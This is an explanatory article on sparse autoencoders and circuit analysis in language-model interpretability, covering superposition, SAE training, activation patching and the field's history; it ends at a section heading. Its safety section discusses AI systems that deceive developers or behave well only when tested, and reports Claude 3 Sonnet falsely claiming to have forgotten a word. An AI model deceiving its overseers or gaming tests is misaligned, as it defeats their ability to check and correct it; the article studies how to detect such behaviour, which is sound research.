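# The academic boom in sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis after 2023

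## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why did safety researchers want one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but that procedure sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they mean. Two of the field's best-known methods are the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into pieces a person may be able to name, and circuit analysis, which traces the parts of a network that together carry out a task. A few company laboratories and online forum writers, many of them worried about dangerous AI, developed these methods in their present form. After 2023 the methods became a large academic subject, with university groups, shared tools and workshops at the main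 machine-learning conferences.

The ideas behind SAEs predate the safety concerns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces interest in what a network's units encode back to the 1980s. It places SAEs in a line of work on sparse coding that includes a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field on describing data with a few active elements out of many.

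### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for the token it is processing. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noted in a summary of its early work for a general audience that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate individual neurons, and see how the output changes.

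Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a neuron tends to respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known vision model has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one fires, researchers can't tell from that alone which of these things it is responding to.

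The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions (entries in the list of numbers). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across the whole list. The further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features and is hard to interpret on its own.

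Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then rebuild all five. The last step was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

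Overlapping directions interfere with each other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is on at strength 1 and the rest are off, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0. A negative offset of 0.31 before the ReLU removes this false reading, but it also lowers the true reading by 0.31. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in general terms. If the features on either side of a third are on together, the false reading along the third doubles to 0.62, and the offset removes only half of it. Rarity matters so much because rare features are seldom on at the same time. Larger spaces also have far more room, since the number of almost-perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

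Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature. They considered three definitions and used the last, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Not every feature seems to be a single direction, either. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of meaningful features with a more complicated geometry. Superposition is also not the only proposed explanation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, mention the possibility that random noise during training spreads one feature redundantly over several neurons.

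Bricken and colleagues spent a good while trying to build networks without superposition. They gave up partly because a small calculation showed that training on next-token prediction can produce polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible. Suppose there is a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The group therefore turned to decomposing an ordinary network after training.

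### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes an activation, rewrites it as a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the original from that list. The encoder does the rewriting. For each entry i of the long list, it multiplies the activation x by a learned set of weights wᵢ, adds a learned offset cᵢ and applies the ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder has a learned direction dᵢ for each entry. It scales every direction by its entry, adds them all up and adds a constant b, which gives the rebuilt activation x̂:

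x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The set of directions is the dictionary, and the list of entries is the code. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so as to make the following quantity small on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher picks. This form requires every direction to have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the entries tiny and the directions very long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each entry in the penalty by the length of its direction.

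A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constant b is zero.

| Code | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | L1 cost | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

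The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild the activation exactly, so they have the same reconstruction error. Their L1 penalties are 7 and 5, so the total loss is lower for the second code, which has only one active entry.

With a coefficient c on the direction (0.6, 0.8), the loss is (5 − c)² + 0.1c. Its slope, −2(5 − c) + 0.1, is zero at c = 4.95, so the loss is lowest slightly below the feature's true strength of 5. The lower coefficient reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. This underestimate of the feature's strength is called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs, and researchers later changed the penalty to reduce it.

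The encoder's weights have to differ from the dictionary directions. The overlaps of (3, 4) with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5, so an encoder that only measured overlap would switch on all three entries. Weights of (1, −0.75) for the first entry would work, for example, because they give 3 on the activation (3, 0) and 0 on (3, 4). Finding the sparsest code exactly is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-step encoder partly because it needs little enough compute to handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access.

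Training favors the description with the smallest penalty, which may not be the one the network uses. If the network had actually stored two separate properties at strengths 3 and 4, the SAE would have reported a single property at strength 5, with perfect reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the general point that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that separate evidence is needed to show that an SAE has recovered the network's own structure.

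### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results in October 2023. They studied a very weak language model, a transformer (the standard architecture for such models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with sizes ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Other researchers had reached the method independently after the toy-model paper, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented their version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

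Training an SAE produces feature directions but doesn't label them. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or another language model proposes what those texts have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the resulting label as a hypothesis. Researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active and how the model's output will change if they turn the feature up or off.

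The most thorough example in the 2023 paper is a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was weakly active to 98% where it was strongly active. On the common prefix "al-", the feature was sometimes inactive while another Arabic feature was active. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence from 1 to 10, the continuation changed in a way consistent with the feature's label. These interventions are fairly independent evidence because the SAE was trained only on activations, without information about their later effects.

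No single neuron matched the feature. The neuron whose activity correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence for one feature, but the researchers picked it because a program can easily recognise Arabic characters. They said a feature for text about fantasy games would be much harder to check.

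In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a model that people actually used, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, halfway through the model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, which means they never fired across 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live features.

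The features were much more abstract than those of 2023. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent mistake. When they lowered it sharply on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

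Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value. When asked about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's public account.

Templeton and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well a label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), on roughly 1,000 activating examples for each of several features. Strong activations scored high and weak ones much lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that by the paper's own scoring, the median text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations matter most because they affect behaviour most. That seems right, but it only partly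 answers the objection. Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum shows that the direction can drive the output, but gives little help to somebody who sees a weak activation in ordinary use and has to decide what it means.

A feature's activity can also be a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and removed features one at a time to measure how each affected the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California affected the answer but ranked 97th by activity.

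### The safety argument

Anthropic's researchers had safety in mind from the start. In an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), one of the leaders of this work, presented resolving superposition as the foundation for everything the field hoped to do later. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition. The reasoning runs roughly as follows, and several of its steps are assumptions.

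1. A capable AI system might pursue aims that its developers did not intend, or deceive them about what it is doing. This is an assumption, and people disagree about how likely and how serious the danger is.

2. Developers mainly check systems by their behaviour. A system that could tell a test from real use, and behaved well only in the test, would pass. Given that ability, the conclusion follows by logic alone. Whether a particular system has the ability is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues hold that the standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and adversarial testing, are not robust to deception of this kind.

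3. A system that behaves well because it has recognised a test must compute that recognition somewhere. This much is close to a truism. That the computation leaves a readable trace in the activations, in the shape of directions for "this is a test" or "hide this", is an assumption, and it is the linear picture of features over again.

4. An SAE will find the relevant features and researchers will label them correctly. This is also an assumption, and a demanding one. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. If a dictionary is that incomplete, the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

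5. The readings will stay accurate on inputs unlike those on which the SAE trained. Here there was a little encouraging evidence, since features learned from text also worked on images, but Templeton and colleagues called it very preliminary.

If all five steps hold, developers would have evidence that a model could not fake by behaving well in a test. Even partial success might help, because testers could use a suspicious feature to decide where to look.

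An SAE can find features in a model's activations without researchers specifying them in advance. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs labelled examples of the property it detects. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do within a conversation, and the model claimed to have done it. The features active just before the reply included one for internal conflict and dilemmas, which the researchers say they might not have thought to look for. When they set this feature to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

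This is a weak demonstration of deception detection, because it rests on one simple prompt and the researchers knew beforehand that the answer was untrue. The comparison with probes was also limited. Simple directions built from the same few examples were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, but Templeton and colleagues claimed this only for cases with very few examples. They left later studies to test whether SAEs also beat probes trained on plenty of data.

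"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reported features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned readers against alarm. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal, and there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". The paper did not show that any feature was useful for safety. It showed only that many seemed plausibly useful, and the researchers hoped others would find out whether they were.

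## How do researchers find a circuit?

A labelled dictionary shows which features are active when a model answers a question, but many of them have little effect on the answer, as the Kobe Bryant example showed. Circuit analysis looks for the parts of the network that affect the answer. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given task, drawn as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the influences between them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as the smallest such part. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically test whether the parts they found are enough for the task and leave open whether a smaller set would do.

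The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many later papers also study. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model assigns to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

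### Three runs and a score

The basic tool is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a slightly different sentence. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for instance, makes "John" the right answer.
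3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the saved one from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards "Mary", that component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual score is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores. For example, if the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other component.

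Patching can only find components that respond to a difference between the two sentences. Both sentences above are in English and call for a name, so a component that responds to either feature has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that respond to the language.

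The kind of corruption also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda tried both swapping a name and adding random noise to the model's representation of it, and found that the two methods flagged different parts of GPT-2 small. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't reach on ordinary text, and recommend swapping.

### The indirect-object circuit

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and one MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention pattern is how much it takes from each token. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each token's activation separately. Wang and colleagues focused on the model's 144 attention heads and worked backwards from the output.

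"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching, a more precise version of patching. Ordinary patching lets the new activation affect everything after it, while path patching limits the effect to one chosen target, so a researcher can tell whether a head acts on that target directly or through another head. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no single right answer.

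Three heads in the late layers had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. On average they placed 59% of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The group called the three heads Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, make the name they attend to less likely. The researchers speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

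The researchers then looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. They found four earlier heads, active at the last token, that attend mostly to the second "John". When they patched these heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The researchers named the four heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

The S-Inhibition Heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first one. A second route has two steps. Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and Induction Heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". Both routes mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs that carried a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched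 the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

In plain words, the algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

To test the account, the group knocked out every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average over the three-name sentences. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the model uses this algorithm, repeating Mary's name as well could fool it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

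The circuit did worse on the researchers' hardest test, which checked whether it was complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This roughly held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would most strongly contradict their claim, they found some for which the circuit's and the model's results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also explain little about the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

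### How redundancy hides a component

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the job, and the group identified eight of them as Backup Name Movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backups. A researcher relying on that knockout alone would have concluded that the Name Movers matter little, although they normally write the answer.

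Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, which needs only one of its two inputs. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run shows whether a component is necessary, and neither input to an OR gate is. Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run shows whether a component is sufficient, and either input is. An AND gate needs both inputs, so corrupting either one has an effect, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

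Backups usually compensate for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of it. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would appear to add 0.6, which is small but still visible. Plain patching can still miss important heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time on this task, they detected at most one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and a lot of inspection by hand.

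### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the model's full graph of heads and MLPs and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge by replacing the edge's activation with the one from the corrupted run. It then measures how far the reduced graph's predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out permanently.

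One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tests. It tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, and its results depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the corrupted sentences. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits they compared its results against probably contain mistakes.

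ACDC saves human labour but takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model separately for every edge. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that ACDC, like other automated methods, also doesn't reveal what any node means.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of each patch with calculus. Write L for the metric, such as the logit difference, and e for an activation. The gradient ∂L/∂e says how fast L changes when e moves slightly. For a corrupted activation inserted into a clean run, the estimate is

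L(patched) ≈ L(clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. To take invented numbers again, if the patch would change a two-number activation by (0.5, −2) and the gradient is (−4, 0.5), the estimated change in L is −2 − 1 = −3. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, supplies the gradient for every activation in the model. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore replace thousands of patched runs.

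Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge this way and kept the highest-scoring ones. Their method matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the one task where they compared the estimates with the true effects, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27) and the estimates tended to be about twice the true size.

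The formula assumes a linear effect, but the true effect may be nonlinear. Suppose L = e², and a patch moves e from 1 to 0. The true change is −1, but the gradient at e = 1 is 2, so the formula gives −2. The method can also underestimate effects. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make it overlook components that matter, and proposed corrections for both. They and Syed's group gave much the same advice, which is to use the fast estimate to narrow down the candidates and then run actual patching on the remaining candidates.

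### From heads to features

All of these searches can return a list of heads and MLPs, but a whole MLP is a very coarse unit. Marks and colleagues (2025) built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so swapping in its reconstruction would change the model's behaviour even if no feature were edited. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that sparse feature circuits therefore keep the leftover error as a separate node. As a result, part of the circuit may be an error term that nobody can interpret.

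Marks and colleagues also improved the estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean activation. In the example above, the gradient falls evenly from 2 to 0, so the average is 1 and the estimated change is exactly −1. The procedure requires several backward passes instead of one, and Arora and colleagues used ten.

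SAE features on either side of an MLP don't explain what happens inside it. The signal from one feature to another passes through thousands of neurons, and how each neuron transforms it depends on the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) traced circuits with transcoders instead. A transcoder is structured like an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so a researcher can replace the MLP with it.

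A transcoder feature with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A later feature reads the stream through its encoder weights wⱼ. Ignoring attention heads and the rescaling between layers, the earlier feature contributes fᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ) to the later one. The term wⱼ · dᵢ depends only on the two transcoders, so it is the same for every input. If it is 0.4 and the earlier feature has strength 5, the contribution is 2. But the transcoder only approximates the MLP, and it may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP.

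In 2025 researchers at Anthropic combined these ideas in attribution graphs. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. For each prompt, they drew a separate graph using a replacement model that had linear approximations in place of the nonlinear steps, so that each feature's input was a sum of contributions from earlier features. Their best-known example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", which suggests that the model identifies the state before answering.

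### Are the neurons sparse enough already?

Training transcoders for every layer takes a lot of compute and has to be repeated for each new model. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, argue that this may be unnecessary for tracing circuits. They raise two objections to the earlier comparisons in which neurons had performed poorly.

An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then mixes all the neurons together to form its output. One problem with earlier work was that researchers had generally treated the numbers after the mixing as "neurons". When Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers from before the mixing, in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

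The other complaint was that the averaged gradients are noisy in deep models. The group instead held the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the given prompt and used a single backward pass. This method, RelP, also came first among attribution methods on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding. In a test of subject-verb agreement, such as whether "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" or "do", about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, matching SAE features.

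They then repeated the Dallas example. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups Anthropic reported, even though they used a different model and no transcoder. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

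This is good evidence that small circuits don't require a learned dictionary, at least on short questions and sentences built from templates. It is weaker evidence that neurons are easy to interpret. A neuron that helps choose verb endings may do several unrelated things elsewhere, and choosing 23 neurons out of 257 for their clear descriptions tends to make the circuit look simpler than it is. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also traced edges, they needed about 100,000 to recover 80% of the behaviour on the verb task. They have released their code, and a follow-up tool called ADAG is designed to automate the whole process, including the descriptions.

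### Why a successful patch can mislead

Patching a single direction, such as a feature, can create an activation that the model would never produce, whereas patching heads or whole layers swaps in one that it did produce. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a direction can give convincing but false evidence that the model uses a particular mechanism. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary, this happens when the direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that is normally dormant but could affect the output.

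In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the model uses it. The second, b, is 0 on all ordinary sentences, though later layers would favour "Mary" if it rose. The model gets its answer through other components. The clean activation is then (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0).

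Now a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The clean activation's overlap with that direction is 1, and the corrupted one's is −1. To match the clean value, the patch adds (1, 1) to the corrupted activation, which gives (0, 1). Since b is now 1, the answer changes to "Mary". The patch has turned a difference in a, which had no effect on the answer, into a change in b.

Patching both numbers together would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing, so comparing the two patches exposes the problem in this case. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend related checks, such as using replacement values that occur naturally and testing for alternative pathways. They also note that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when its explanation is wrong. The diagonal direction does steer this imaginary model towards "Mary", but a safety monitor that used b to predict the model's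 answer would read 0 on every ordinary sentence.

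## How did a lab and forum project reach the universities?

When OpenAI researchers began publishing on circuits in 2020, people at universities were already studying the insides of language models. Many of them worked in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language. The people who later developed circuit analysis and SAEs mostly came from elsewhere, and the two groups had little contact for several years.

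### From image models to language models

The circuits work began with image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened a series of articles called the Circuits thread in Distill, an online journal. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Some of their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. They read a curve-detecting algorithm off the network's weights and then set weights by hand to carry it out, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. They admitted that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal.

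In "Zoom In", which states no safety goal, Olah and colleagues compared their work to looking at cells through an early microscope. They wanted interpretability researchers to follow the standards of natural science by making claims about small parts of a network that an experiment could refute.

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit Olah with coining it. At the time, most interpretability research on image models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer, and many researchers had come to distrust these maps. Olah later recalled a senior colleague at Google telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to reconsider.

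Some of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they started a second series, Transformer Circuits, and switched to language models in 2021. Early on, they studied how induction heads, which also appear in the indirect-object circuit, work with other heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond earlier research, which had described attention heads one at a time.

### From a forum post to a conference paper

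Anthropic's toy-model paper of 2022 left open how to get features out of superposition. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed an answer. They published it as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper, for his comments.

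The group built artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained an SAE on them. They scored the SAE by finding the direction in its learned dictionary most similar to each true feature, then averaging these similarities. They had thought the SAE might rebuild the activations well using the wrong features, and were slightly surprised that it recovered nearly all the true ones, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than needed.

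No one has a list of a real model's true features, so the group compared dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should largely agree, but the ones trained on a small language model often didn't. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected these SAEs had not been trained long enough.

Near the end of the report, the researchers questioned whether the project was worth continuing "in light of our AI safety goals". They expected it to be scientifically useful because it would let people study how language models compute. But they worried that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models, which would make the method useless for checking frontier systems regularly during training. They tentatively estimated that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing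 that number because people read too much into it.

Two teams took up the method in 2023. One was Bricken's at Anthropic, which described mechanistic interpretability as "one of our longest-term research bets on AI safety" when it announced the results on the Alignment Forum. Sharkey supervised the other team, Huben and colleagues, whose paper opens with the concern that AI systems might deceive people to pursue undesirable goals. Many researchers cite their preprint as Cunningham et al. because it lists the authors in a different order. It names no university among the authors' affiliations, which are EleutherAI (an open research group), MATS (a training programme for safety researchers), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research.

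The paper compared SAE features with several alternatives, the sort of comparison that conference reviewers look for. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57, for a feature that responded mainly to the number 5. On average, SAE features beat random directions, individual activation dimensions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Huben and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 before it reached the main ICLR conference in 2024.

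In his retrospective on the Conjecture report, Sharkey guessed that it sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results had drawn criticism, and he thought the two follow-up papers partly vindicated it.

### The researchers who were already there

Academics were studying the internals of language networks long before the lab and forum project began. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study by Elman, who used a statistical method to follow the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers used probing to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length.

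These researchers soon had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which was first held in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. In 2020 the ACL's annual conference added a track for interpretability and analysis.

Researchers had also argued at length about what their methods proved. In badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its labelled examples, so its success may reveal little about the model. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and some removed information from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that SAEs share part of this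 problem, because finding a readable feature doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Circuits researchers and NLP researchers knew little of each other, partly because of where they published. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research from the circuits community appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it could speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed, and its members may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

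The original focus on images also mattered. Saphra had found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were over three times as likely to cite the main computer-vision conference as any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. Circuit analysis differed markedly from the usual methods for image models, but when its practitioners moved to language, they entered a field where people had been pursuing similar goals for years.

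### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

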